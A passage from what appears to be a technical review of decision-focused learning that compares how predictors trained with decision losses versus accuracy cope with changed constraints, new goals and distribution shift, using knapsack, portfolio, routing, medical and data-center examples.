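| DBB | 2.51 | 1.85 | 6.16 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 4.26 |
| LAVA | 0.64 | 0.44 | 2.19 | 7.20 | 1.35 | 5.40 |
| PEAR | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.63 | 0.44 | 1.23 |

At degree 8 and capacity 0.3, every decision-focused method except LAVA had much lower regret than accuracy training. When capacity was 0.9 instead, every one except PEAR had higher regret than accuracy training. At degree 2 and capacity 0.9, PFYL had 36 times the regret of accuracy training.

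Lee and colleagues think accuracy training does badly at 0.3 because the choice of items depends on how their values rank, which DFL captures and accuracy training does not. Ranking does matter. If all items weigh the same, the best load is the most valuable items that fit, whatever their exact values. If weights differ, ranking the items by value per unit of weight gives the best load when the solver may split an item, and usually a good one when it may not.

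But a predictor that had learned the whole ranking would do well at every capacity, and most of these predictors do badly at 0.9. They have learned which items belong on each side of the training cutoff, which is less than a full ranking. Suppose six items of equal weight have these invented values:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
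| Prediction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

With room for three items, the solver picks A, B and C, which is the best load. The SPO+ loss is also zero, so training would not change this prediction. With room for only one item, the solver picks B instead of A and loses 2 out of 12, or 17%. With room for five, it leaves out E instead of F and loses 2 out of 40, or 5%.

The distance from the training capacity of 0.5 matters. A capacity of 0.9 is twice as far from it as 0.3 is, and at 0.9 the decision is which few items to leave out. At capacity 0.7 and degree 8, SPO+ still had a regret of 1.19%, compared with 2.04% for accuracy training. SPO+ lost its lead somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9 at degrees 4, 6 and 8.

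At degree 2, the accuracy-trained model fits the values so well that its regret falls steadily as the knapsack grows and fewer items are left out. At degree 8, its linear predictions cannot fit all the values, and its regret nearly doubles when the capacity drops to 0.3. The DFL predictors also get many values wrong, but their errors around the training cutoff cause less regret, and most of that advantage remains at 0.3. This agrees with Liu's point that discarding information can help a model that is too simple and hurt one that is not.

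SPO+ had far more trouble with the new trip than with the new capacities, and the form of the constraints helps explain why. Every route has to get from one corner to the other, so errors on different streets can cancel on all permitted routes at once and stay hidden. A knapsack can hold any set of items that fits, so an error in one item's value always affects the comparison between some load with the item and the same load without it.

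An error can still go uncorrected if it never affects a decision in the training data. Xu and colleagues give a simple example in which the solver picks a number between −½ and ½ to minimize its product with a cost that always lies between 1 and 2. The best choice is always −½, and any predicted cost of 1 or more, even 100, has an SPO+ loss of zero. They prove that, with unlimited data and costs symmetric about their mean, SPO+ recovers the average costs, except for errors that can never affect any decision, if and only if every shift in the costs other than these errors would sometimes change the best decision.

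In the knapsack, an item that is always selected at a capacity of 0.5 is like the cost in this example. Its predicted value can be almost anything high enough to get it selected, and the exact value matters only when a smaller capacity might exclude it. An item whose value is above the cutoff in some cases and below it in others is easier to learn, because the same linear predictor has to fit both kinds of case.

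PEAR had lower regret than accuracy training at every degree and capacity, though the two were practically tied at degree 2 and capacity 0.9. Lee and colleagues' figures contradict their claims that PEAR was the best method throughout the capacity test and that it degraded least among the DFL methods in all three tests. SPO+ beat PEAR at capacity 0.3 for degrees 2 and 4. At degree 8, DBB's regret rose slightly less than PEAR's both on the new trip (16.2 points against 17.2) and at capacity 0.3 (1.08 against 1.19), although DBB ended with higher regret both times. SPO+ reached the ten-minute training limit on the knapsack at every degree, so its results might change with longer training.

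### Allowing bets on falling prices

The third test uses real stock returns from 2010 to 2024, for companies in the S&P 100 index. The predictor is DLinear, a simple linear model for time series, which looks at the past 63 trading days and predicts returns over the next 21. The solver then chooses portfolio weights $z$ by solving

$$\min_z\ \frac{\lambda}{2} z^\top \Sigma z - \hat\mu^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \textstyle\sum_i z_i = 1,\ \ z_i \ge \ell ,$$

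where $\hat\mu$ holds the predicted returns, $\Sigma$ measures how the returns vary together, and $\lambda = 2$ sets the penalty on risk. In training, $\ell = 0$, so the solver can only buy. A limit of −0.1 lets it short-sell, or bet against, any single stock for up to 10% of the portfolio's value. The other decision-focused methods in this test are QPTH and CvxpyLayers, two differentiable solver layers.

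| Training method | ℓ = 0 (training) | ℓ = −0.1 | ℓ = −0.3 | ℓ = −0.5 | ℓ = −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 90.8 | 119.9 | 126.4 | 130.6 | 138.3 |
| QPTH | 87.9 | 129.3 | 145.5 | 152.4 | 162.4 |
| CvxpyLayers | 87.4 | 129.8 | 149.0 | 156.9 | 167.6 |
| PEAR | 85.4 | 124.1 | 136.5 | 142.6 | 153.4 |

When only purchases were allowed, the three decision-focused methods had slightly lower regret than accuracy training, but the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds. Once short-selling was allowed, accuracy training had the lowest regret at every limit, and its lead over each of the others grew as the limit loosened.

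When the solver can only buy, it gives a stock with a poor forecast a weight of zero. Forecasts of −1% and −10% may then lead to the same portfolio, in which case decision-focused training doesn't penalize confusing them. With short-selling, the forecast determines how much to bet against the stock, so the same mistake costs money. In the projection theorem's terms, removing an active constraint frees a direction in which errors had not affected training. With short-selling, the four methods also rank in the same order by regret as by prediction error: MSE (1.11), PEAR (1.46), QPTH (1.47) and CvxpyLayers (1.49).

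The change is larger than a limit of −0.1 suggests because the limit applies to each stock separately. With about a hundred stocks, the solver could bet several times the value of the whole portfolio on falling prices, and only the risk penalty limits the size of those bets. This may be why regret jumps so much at the first step and rises more slowly afterwards.

None of these forecasts was good enough for short-selling. The best portfolio in hindsight normally earns more than its risk penalty, so a regret above 100% means that the chosen portfolios together earned less than their own risk penalties. The percentages understate how much the losses grew, because regret is divided by the value of the best portfolio, which short-selling also raises. Accuracy training did the least damage, but an investor would have done better to keep the old constraint.

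With short-selling, the regret of accuracy training has a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.1 or 0.2 points, against 0.9 to 7.1 points for the other methods. But all the seeds use the same stocks and are tested on the same final fifth of the period, so this low variation is little evidence of how the methods would compare in another market.

### Smaller changes and other data

Xu and colleagues also tested changed constraints on real data, and SPO+ did better there. One test used KuaiRec, a recommendation data set that records an outcome for every user-item pair, so the regret of any list of recommendations can be computed exactly. The solver picked the best 5, 10 or 15 items for users who were not in the training data. This is a knapsack problem in which every item weighs the same, so only the ranking around the cutoff matters. A linear predictor trained with SPO+ had the best results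 of the main methods at all three list lengths.

In their portfolio test, they raised the cap on each of 48 industries' share of the portfolio from 10% to 12%. The methods had similar regret under the new cap, even though some had prediction errors up to seven times as large as others. In Lee and colleagues' route and portfolio tests, by contrast, the methods with larger prediction errors mostly had higher regret after the constraints changed.

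The size of the change can explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' portfolio problem is linear, so if the cap is the only limit besides investing all the money, the solver fills each industry up to the cap, starting with the highest forecast return. With a cap of 10%, it puts an equal share into each of the top ten. With a cap of 12%, it fills the top eight and puts the remaining 4% into the ninth. The order within the top ten now matters, which it didn't before, but most of the money stays where it was. Under either cap, a predictor can be badly wrong about the other 38 industries as long as it keeps them out of the top ten.

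## Can a trained predictor serve a different optimization problem?

A delivery company might want to use one model of travel times to plan both single trips and whole delivery rounds, and to keep using it if the company's priorities change. Whether a decision-focused predictor works for a new problem depends on how that problem differs from the one it was trained on.

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
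|---|---|---|
| The case | Tomorrow's traffic, or the streets of another town | The goal and the kind of decision |
| The goal | Fuel counts as well as time | How traffic behaves |
| The kind of problem | The order of twenty deliveries instead of one route | How traffic behaves |

Decision-focused predictors handle new cases well. Their good results on new goals and new kinds of problem come from training that already covered the range of problems they were later used on.

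### New cases of the same problem

Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, report that decision-focused training generalizes better to "unseen tasks". By this they mean new cases drawn from the same source as the training cases, with the same goal. Their problems are Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which decisions follow one another and each affects what happens next. Some of the numbers in each MDP are unknown, and a predictor estimates them from features. They used three problems:

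- An agent crosses a 5×5 grid with hidden cliffs, and the predictor estimates the reward in each cell.
- A ranger searches one of 20 sites at a time for poachers' snares, and the predictor estimates how likely a snare is to appear at each site.
- A health worker visits one of five tuberculosis patients each day for 30 days, and the predictor estimates how likely each patient is to keep taking the medicine.

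The two decision-focused versions are also trained partly for accuracy, since they maximize the estimated value of the resulting plan minus 0.1 times the ordinary prediction loss. They differ in the equation that defines an optimal plan. The baseline minimizes the prediction loss alone. Each problem had seven MDPs for training, one for validation and two for testing, with 100 recorded histories per MDP. Scores are averages over 30 runs, and higher is better.

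| Problem | Recorded behavior | Accuracy training | DFL, policy gradient | DFL, Bellman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Random | −12.0 ± 1.3 | −11.2 ± 1.2 | −11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Grid | Near-optimal | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Snares | Random | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Snares | Near-optimal | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 4.3 ± 0.3 |
| Tuberculosis | Random | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 38.6 ± 1.6 |
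| Tuberculosis | Near-optimal | 38.7 ± 1.6 | 40.8 ± 1.7 | 41.1 ± 1.7 |

Both versions beat accuracy training in every row, but only the policy-gradient version's lead on snares with near-optimal records clearly exceeds the uncertainty. Versions that approximated the gradient more crudely sometimes did worse than accuracy training, scoring as low as −0.1 on snares with random records.

On that same problem, training for accuracy produced good plans for the seven parks in the training set and poor ones for the new parks. So decision-focused training can generalize better when there are few training cases. But the ranger's goal never changed, so we can't tell from these results how well the predictor would work for another goal.

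### New goals

Decision-focused training leaves some freedom in the predictions, because different models can lead to equally good decisions. In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) use this freedom to pick a model that also suits other goals.

Their main application is medical treatment. A model predicts how a patient's condition will change after each possible treatment, and a planner uses it to choose the treatments with the highest total reward. The reward is a weighted sum of basic goals, $R_w = \sum_k w_k R_k$, with weights that add up to 1. In cancer treatment, one goal is to shrink the tumor and another is to limit side effects. If a patient cares more about side effects, the weights change but the biology doesn't, so one model could in principle serve every patient.

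Let $J_w(\theta)$ be the reward that a plan really earns under weights $w$ if the planner chose it using a model with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary decision-focused training maximizes $J_{\bar w}(\theta)$ for a single set of weights $\bar w$. Sharma and colleagues' robust decision-focused (RDF) training solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\left[J_w(\theta)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\bar w}(\theta) \ge \delta ,$$

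where $P$ is the range of weights that the user expects and $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable result on the original goal. In practice, they average over evenly spaced weights in that range. Their baselines are accuracy training and decision-focused training for $\bar w$ alone. They also train an "oracle", a separate decision-focused model for each new goal.

In the simplest test, an agent moves right or up across a plane. The true step is 1.5 units to the right or 5 units up, but the model has to use one step length for both directions. The original reward depends only on horizontal position, so decision-focused training learns a length near 1.5, while training for accuracy learns the average, 3.25. The new rewards also give points for height, with a heavy penalty above 13.

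From a height of 10, one more step up ends at 15, over the edge. The decision-focused model predicts 11.5, so the planner takes the step, while the accuracy-trained model predicts 13.25, so the planner avoids it. Across the new rewards, RDF came close to the best result possible with a single step length. Accuracy training generally transferred better than ordinary decision-focused training but less well than RDF.

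The second test used a simulator of brain tumors under chemotherapy. The weight on tumor reduction was 0.75 in training and between 0.5 and 1 afterwards. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, RDF's plans reduced the average tumor diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for ordinary decision-focused training. For patients who could tolerate more, both achieved about 50%. The models' prediction errors (root mean squared error) help explain the difference:

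| Predicted quantity | Accuracy training | Decision-focused | RDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Growing tumor tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
| Dormant tumor tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Damaged dormant cells | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |

RDF had smaller errors than ordinary decision-focused training on all four quantities, although its objective contains no accuracy term. When a model has to support many goals, more of its possible errors have consequences. RDF's error on drug concentration was still twelve times that of a model trained for accuracy. Part of that error was useful, because overestimating the concentration late in treatment made the planner hold back doses when side effects mattered. RDF's predictions were good for planning, but a doctor should not read them as forecasts.

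Sharma and colleagues then used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The original reward counted blood pressure and kidney function, and the new ones added oxygen levels and consciousness. RDF again did best. The decision-focused model's performance dropped sharply as the weights moved away from the original goal. The model trained for accuracy was steadier but performed poorly throughout. These results are estimates from past treatment records, since nobody treated patients according to the plans.

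The paper's theory is weaker evidence than its experiments. It gives an upper limit on how far a decision-focused model's value estimates can be off under a new reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is 90, even though no plan can earn more than 10 in total. In a simulation with 20 states, the decision-focused model's actual error was larger than the limit guaranteed for RDF when the weights were far enough from the original ones.

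All the new rewards were mixtures of the same two goals, with weights inside the range used in training. If a hospital later decided to include the cost of treatment, its reward would fall outside that range. RDF also takes a lot of computation, because every training step needs a new plan for each set of weights. This was manageable for the cancer model, whose planner took less than a second, but Sharma and colleagues note that a planner based on a neural network takes hours to train.

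Training a predictor for accuracy requires neither a list of future goals nor a solver, so it is the least demanding way to prepare for change. It did best on the new trip tested by Lee and colleagues but did poorly in intensive care, where the model was too simple.

### Training on several problems at once

A company that knows which problems it will face can include all of them in training. Tang and Khalil (2022), in *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, do this by adding up the decision losses:

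$$\sum_t u_t\, L_t(\hat c, c) + v\,\text{MSE}(\hat c, c).$$

Here $L_t$ is the SPO+ or PFYL loss on task $t$, and $u_t$ and $v$ are weights. The optional accuracy term requires recorded costs. Some versions use equal weights, while others use GradNorm to adjust them during training so that no task's gradient dominates.

The main test used a road network with 30 locations. Some tasks were to find the shortest path between two places, and others were to find the shortest round trip through 15 to 22 places. All tasks used the same predicted travel times. The baselines were a predictor trained for accuracy and a separate decision-focused predictor for each task, trained with or without an accuracy term. Separate predictors are awkward here because they give different travel times for the same road.

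In Tang and Khalil's charts, joint training with GradNorm and an accuracy term generally had the lowest regret with 100 training cases. Training only for accuracy gave lower prediction error but much higher regret. Adding more tasks helped, especially on the round trips. With 1,000 training cases, joint training lost its advantage over separate predictors, so its main benefit was making better use of scarce data.

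In another test, three fictional species crossed the same terrain at different costs. The network used the same early layers for all three species and separate final layers for each. Here too, separate predictors caught up as the amount of data grew. A fourth species would need its own final layers, which would require more training.

The tests used only tasks from the training set. Whether a jointly trained predictor would suit a new task depends on which comparisons the training tasks cover. On Lee and colleagues' grid, the trips to the bottom right and the top right depend on separate sets of 16 numbers, so training on both leaves only 8 of the 40 dimensions of the cost vector uncovered. For example, an error in those dimensions might add the same amount to all five horizontal streets between two neighboring columns of junctions. Any route that crosses between those columns without doubling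 back uses exactly one of those streets, so the error can't change which of these routes is chosen.

Two well-chosen trips would therefore cover the comparisons for every direct trip on the grid. More trips toward the bottom right would add no new comparisons, so the variety of the training problems matters more than their number.

### Adding accuracy to the loss

A company that can't list its future optimization problems can still add an accuracy term to the decision loss. If two predictors lead to the same decisions, this term favors the more accurate one. RDF also chooses between such predictors, but it does so by testing them on other goals, so the company must know what those goals are.

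In Tang and Khalil's experiments, adding the accuracy term consistently improved SPO+ even on the tasks it was trained for, so the term need not reduce decision quality. Sharma and colleagues argue that such mixtures fail when the new goal is very different from the old one, but their baselines don't include one.

In *DT2*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) tested a mixed loss on digital twins, virtual models that let people try out plans before using them. The loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the simulation error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty for ranking the plans in the wrong order. Because the plans' true values are unknown, the researchers estimate them from recorded data. With $\lambda = 0.1$, average regret over six control tasks and five kinds of network fell from 4.08 to 1.88, while mean squared error rose from 1.21 to 1.41.

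Another experiment used a cancer simulator to compare 11 treatment plans that were not in the training set. Regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3, with standard errors of about 18. The treatment options were new, but the reward was the same as in training.

One of their small examples shows why a mixed loss can still fail on a new problem. An action $a$ changes a quantity by $a - a^3$, larger changes are better, and the model can only be a straight line. The training actions range from −1.5 to 1.5, and the best-fitting line slopes downward. When the user compares the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, the best is 0.58, but the best-fitting line ranks −0.58 first. Training with the mixed loss tilts the line upward, which puts the three actions in the right order. If the user later compares −1.3, 0 and 1.3, the best action is −1.3. The best-fitting line would rank it first, but the upward line ranks 1.3 first,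 which is the worst of the three.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, limit this danger by leaving an existing predictor unchanged and training a small correction on top of it. The correction multiplies each predicted cost by a factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$:

$$\tilde c_i = \hat c_i\left[(1-\epsilon) + 2\epsilon\,\sigma(h_i(x))\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is a function with values between 0 and 1, and decision-focused training determines $h$. They prove that the correction can raise the root mean squared error by at most $\epsilon\lVert\hat c\rVert/\sqrt d$ for $d$ predicted costs. The method also works with decision trees and simulations, which gradient descent can't adjust directly.

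The accurate prediction for the short trip was 6.2 minutes by the highway, 6 by the ring road and 10 through downtown, so the van took the ring road, which was actually slower. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the correction can lower the highway to 5.58 minutes and raise the ring road to 6.6, which is enough to make the van choose the highway. The error can grow by at most 0.76 minutes. If the highway closes, the van still chooses the ring road over downtown, because the ring road's corrected time is at most 6.6 minutes and downtown's is at least 9.

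More generally, when all costs are positive, the correction can't reverse the order of two routes whose predicted totals differ by more than a factor of $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, or about 1.22 here. This holds for any trip, even one that was not in training. Yang and colleagues designed the limit for small data sets, and they report that the corrected predictors led to better decisions than the uncorrected ones on network flows, portfolios and ride-hailing subsidies. The method also keeps the original predictor, so a company that expects its problem to change can switch off the correction when it no longer fits.

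### Retraining

Retraining for the new problem removes the mismatch if the old records include the true costs, since those determine the best decision for any new goal or constraint. But some records contain only good decisions. Tang and Khalil cite a routing challenge run by Amazon and MIT, whose data include experienced drivers' routes but not the travel costs behind them. PFYL can learn from such routes, but they don't show the best route for a different problem. Accuracy training and mixed losses also require recorded costs.

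Most decision-focused methods also take a lot of computing time, because they run a solver for every training example. One shortcut is to replace the solver with a faster neural network trained to imitate it. Kotary, Di Vito and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Joint Models of Prediction and Optimization*, found that this can fail badly. They predicted the prices of 50 assets and chose portfolios with a penalty on risk. They generated the features by passing the true prices through a random network, and more layers in that network made the prices harder to recover. The table gives regret in percent for the best version of each method.

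| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training | 2.9 | 4.5 | 91.3 |
| DFL with the exact solver | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| DFL with a fixed stand-in | 154.4 | 119.3 | 114.7 |
| The same, starting from an accurate predictor | 14.8 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Network that maps features directly to decisions | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The stand-in works well on realistic prices like those it was trained on, but becomes unreliable as the predictor trains and its outputs drift away from them. Errors that don't affect the exact solver's solution, such as adding the same amount to every price, can also push inputs outside the stand-in's training range. Starting from an accurate predictor keeps the inputs more realistic at first, which makes regret much lower. The fixed stand-in also failed on two harder problems. On power generation at two layers, its regret was 389%, compared with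 1.4% for accuracy training.

Kotary and colleagues drop the price predictions and train one network to go straight from features to decisions. It did better than the exact solver's pipeline at eight layers, and it runs faster. But as they acknowledge, it doesn't predict prices that another solver could use, so a new optimization problem requires training a new network.

Other work keeps the solver but calls it less often. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes a method for problems such as matching, knapsacks and shortest paths. The method periodically solves the downstream problem and records how much each constraint limits the objective. Between these updates, it trains on targets adjusted for the constraints, with nearly as little computation as ordinary training for accuracy. On two classes of problem, it equaled or beat existing decision-focused methods with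 far fewer solver calls.

If the problem keeps changing, the predictor can keep training during use. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) give two algorithms that update the predictor as the objective and the data change. They prove limits on how much the total loss can exceed that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight, and that of a benchmark that changes over time. In a knapsack experiment, the algorithms outperformed two standard methods.

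Updating a predictor after each decision works better for gradual changes than for sudden ones, such as a road closure. When a sudden change happens, the company could use a backup predictor trained for accuracy until it has retrained the decision-focused one.

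## What happens when the data distribution shifts?

Suppose the delivery company plans the same trip with the same goal, but the traffic changes. Winter brings weather that the training data barely covered, or new drainage stops rain from slowing the ring road. The solver's constraints and objective are the same as in training, so the errors that decision-focused training left uncorrected should matter less than they did when the constraints changed. Direct evidence is scarce because, as *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) notes, research on DFL mostly assumes a fixed distribution.

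### How much an unprotected predictor loses

In *3D-Learning*, Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) measured the damage from distribution shift in data centers that run language models. The operator must set the computing capacity for each of 28 time slots before knowing how many tokens (pieces of text) the requests will involve. Too little capacity degrades the service, and too much wastes energy. The predictor is a small recurrent neural network trained on 751 sequences of conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023.

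The test sets include later conversations and requests for help with code. The table gives each set's Wasserstein distance from the training data. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the cases in one set to turn it into the other.

| Test data | Distance from training data | Normalized regret of plain DFL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations 2023 (no shift) | 0.0001 | 13.0 |
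| Code 2024 and conversations 2024 | 0.069 | 43.6 |
| Conversations 2024 | 0.096 | 10.0 |
| Code 2024 | 0.101 | 61.0 |
| Code 2023 and conversations 2024 | 0.136 | 17.9 |
| Code 2023 | 0.146 | 39.9 |
| Code 2023 and code 2024 | 0.157 | 68.3 |

The predictor did slightly better on conversations from 2024 than on unseen ones from 2023. Its regret was six times as high on code from 2024, even though the statistical distance was almost the same. This supports Liu's warning that the statistical size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does.

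Mixing the two code sets gave higher regret than either set alone. Simply pooling them would have given a regret between the two, so the merging presumably created new patterns, for example by joining pieces of both sets into one sequence.

Prediction error can be just as misleading as distance. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) describes an emergency room with a scarce treatment and two types of patient. Patients of the first type have outcomes that are hard to predict, but they almost never need the treatment. Outcomes for the second type are easier to predict, but these patients differ a lot in how much they need it. If more patients of the first type arrive, the average prediction error rises, but almost any allocation is still good. An increase in the second type lowers the average error while making the decisions harder.

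Wen and colleagues' results show that DFL can fail badly under a shift. They did not test an ordinary predictor trained for accuracy, so their results don't show whether two-stage learning would have failed less.

### Training for the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust DFL prepares for a shift by training on the worst distribution it might bring. The method starts from an ambiguity set, the set of distributions that the predictor should be able to cope with. It then looks for the predictor whose decisions cost least under the worst member of the set:

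$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{B}(P_0, \epsilon)}\ \mathbb{E}_P\left[f(z^*(\hat c), c)\right].$$

Here $f$ is the cost of the decision under the true values, $P_0$ is the training distribution, and $\mathcal{B}(P_0,\epsilon)$ contains every distribution within distance $\epsilon$ of $P_0$. The solver solves the ordinary problem with ordinary predictions, so all the protection comes from training. Other methods choose a plan that hedges against an ambiguity set, and *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) predicts a new set for each case.

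What the predictor is protected against depends on how one measures distance. A φ-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events:

$$D_\phi(P \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\phi\left(\frac{dP}{dP_0}\right)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t\ln t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the company has records of 95 dry days and 5 snowy ones. A φ-divergence set can include a winter with snow on 20 days out of 100. It can't include a flood, because every distribution in the set must give zero probability to anything that has zero probability in training.

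A Wasserstein set can include the flood, because making one day in 100 slower by 100 minutes moves the data by only one minute on average. But the set is defined without regard to whether the new cases make sense, so it can also include days on which the highway is jammed and every road leading to it is empty. Wen and colleagues add that the exact methods for finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set need a convex objective, which neural networks don't provide. The usual approximation perturbs each training case separately, and they consider it too conservative.

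The size of the set matters as well. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive upper bounds on the excess loss after a shift. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. For ordinary training the bound is

$$L\,d + C,$$

and for robust training with a set of radius $r$ it is

$$L\,\max(d - r,\,0) + C_2(r) + C'.$$

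The constant $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the data change, $C$ and $C'$ don't depend on $r$, and $C_2(r)$ is a penalty that grows with $r$. A larger set is closer to the new distribution or contains it. Once the set contains the new distribution, enlarging it further only increases the penalty.

Robust training therefore works best when the company knows roughly how large the shift will be but not what form it will take. Li and colleagues find that another method, robust satisficing, can do better when the company knows the direction of the shift, such as rising demand, but badly underestimates its size. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable level of loss and limits how fast the loss can grow beyond it as the distribution shifts further.

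The bounds don't apply directly to choosing a route. They assume that a small change in the data changes the loss by a proportionally small amount, but a tiny change in a feature can make the solver switch routes and the regret jump.

### How 3D-Learning finds the worst distribution

Wen and colleagues built a set from a diffusion model so that it would include new situations, but only realistic ones. Training a diffusion model adds random noise to real cases in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo each step. To generate a new case, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps.

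The ambiguity set contains every distribution $P_\psi$ that the diffusion model can generate with parameters $\psi$ that still repair the training data well:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{P_\psi}\left[f(z^*(\hat c), c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\psi) \le \epsilon ,$$

where $J$ is the average repair error on the training data. A small $J$ limits the KL divergence $D(P_0 \,\|\, P_\psi)$, which has its arguments in the opposite order from the usual robust version. The order matters because this divergence is infinite if $P_\psi$ leaves out something that happened in training, but it can be finite if $P_\psi$ adds something new. The generated winters can include a flood, but they must also include some ordinary days.

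Training goes through these steps:

1. Train an ordinary diffusion model on the recorded sequences and use it to generate new ones.
2. Use the current predictor and the solver to make a decision for each generated sequence, and compute its cost.
3. Adjust the diffusion model so that sequences with costly decisions become more likely. The solver's decisions give no useful gradient here, so Wen and colleagues use proximal policy optimization, a method from reinforcement learning. It treats the repair steps as actions and the decision cost as a reward, and it limits how far each update can go. To save time, they adjust only the last 10 of 500 steps.
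4. Subtract a penalty of $\alpha J(\psi)$ from the reward. If $J$ exceeds $\epsilon$, raise $\alpha$, and otherwise lower it. Repeat the adjustment several times.
5. Generate a data set from the adjusted model, train the predictor on it with a decision-focused loss, and go back to step 2.

The table compares the result with other ways of training the same network. Two baselines add damaged copies of the training data, with either random noise or 5% of the values set to zero. All figures are normalized regret in percent, and the average covers all seven test sets.

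| Training method | Conversations 2023 (no shift) | Conversations 2024 | Code 2024 | Code 2023 and 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DFL | 13.0 | 10.0 | 61.0 | 68.3 | 36.3 |
| DFL with random noise | 9.5 | 7.2 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 29.2 |
| DFL with values set to zero | 9.7 | 7.1 | 46.5 | 52.2 | 27.7 |
| Robust DFL, Wasserstein set | 6.8 | 8.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 | 33.5 |
| Robust DFL, KL set | 8.0 | 6.0 | 45.6 | 50.7 | 26.1 |
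| 3D-Learning | 5.2 | 2.8 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 16.4 |

3D-Learning had the lowest regret on every test set. The Wasserstein version was slightly worse than plain DFL on the two hardest sets, where protection would have been most useful. Setting values to zero, which doesn't search for a worst case, did nearly as well as the KL version.

However, preparing for a shift may account for only part of the gain. Robust training normally gives up some performance on the original distribution, as the penalty in Li and colleagues' bound suggests. Here, though, 3D-Learning's regret was 60% lower than plain DFL's on unshifted data and 54% lower on the most shifted data. Between those two sets, plain DFL's regret grew 5.3-fold and 3D-Learning's grew 6.1-fold. Plain DFL probably overfitted its 751 training sequences, and the generated data probably also reduced that overfitting.

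Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the decision-focused loss inside 3D-Learning with mean squared error and kept the rest of the procedure. The decision-focused version was only 6.1% better on average, and it was slightly worse on three sets, including the unshifted set and the most shifted one. The version trained with mean squared error must therefore have had about half the average regret of plain DFL, so the training data mattered far more than the loss.

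They also added three kinds of noise to the hardest test set. 3D-Learning's regret was then 46.8% of plain DFL's on average, almost the same as the 46.0% without noise.

Training took 4,900 seconds instead of about 2,100 and used 6.8 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of less than 35 megabytes. Using the trained predictor takes no more time or memory than before. Adjusting the last 15 steps instead of 10 lowered the average regret further, to 15.5%, while adjusting only 5 raised it to 18.9%.

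The best value of the budget $\epsilon$ was about 0.03, and regret was higher with smaller or larger values. Wen and colleagues chose this value by its average performance over several validation sets. A company that has never seen a shift would have to guess the right value.

### When the features become unreliable

The features can also shift because the measurements get worse. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, protect against this by changing the problem that the solver faces during training. If the predicted costs may be wrong by a vector of length up to $\lambda$, the plan with the lowest worst-case cost solves

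$$\min_{z \in S}\ \hat c^\top z + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_* ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the norm dual to the one that measures the error. With ordinary Euclidean length, the penalty is smaller for plans that spread the traffic over several routes. A small change in the predictions then shifts some of the traffic instead of moving all of it at once.

On a random network with 10 junctions and 30 links, the training regret of ordinary SPO+ fluctuated as the training set grew from 20 to 300 cases. A robust variant of SPO+ based on this idea had much steadier regret, which stayed between 3 and 5 from 80 cases on. Replacing the predicted costs with pessimistic ones, without changing the solver's problem, gave almost the same erratic curve as SPO+.

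Caunhye and colleagues also report lower regret for the robust version when the trained predictors received corrupted features. But their simulation is a weak test because, according to their formula, the costs in each case depend on the average features, not on that case's own features. The features therefore carry no information about the costs, and the ideal predictor would ignore them and so be immune to corruption. The experiment also lacks a baseline trained for accuracy.

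### Giving more weight to the worst days

Another way to prepare for a shift is to ask what would happen if the cases where the predictor already does badly became more common. Suppose that over ten days a predictor's regret is 0 on eight days, 2 on one and 10 on another. The mean regret is 1.2, and the mean over the worst fifth of days is 6. Now suppose any of these days may become up to five times as frequent. In the worst case, the two bad days each make up half of all days, and the mean regret is again 6.

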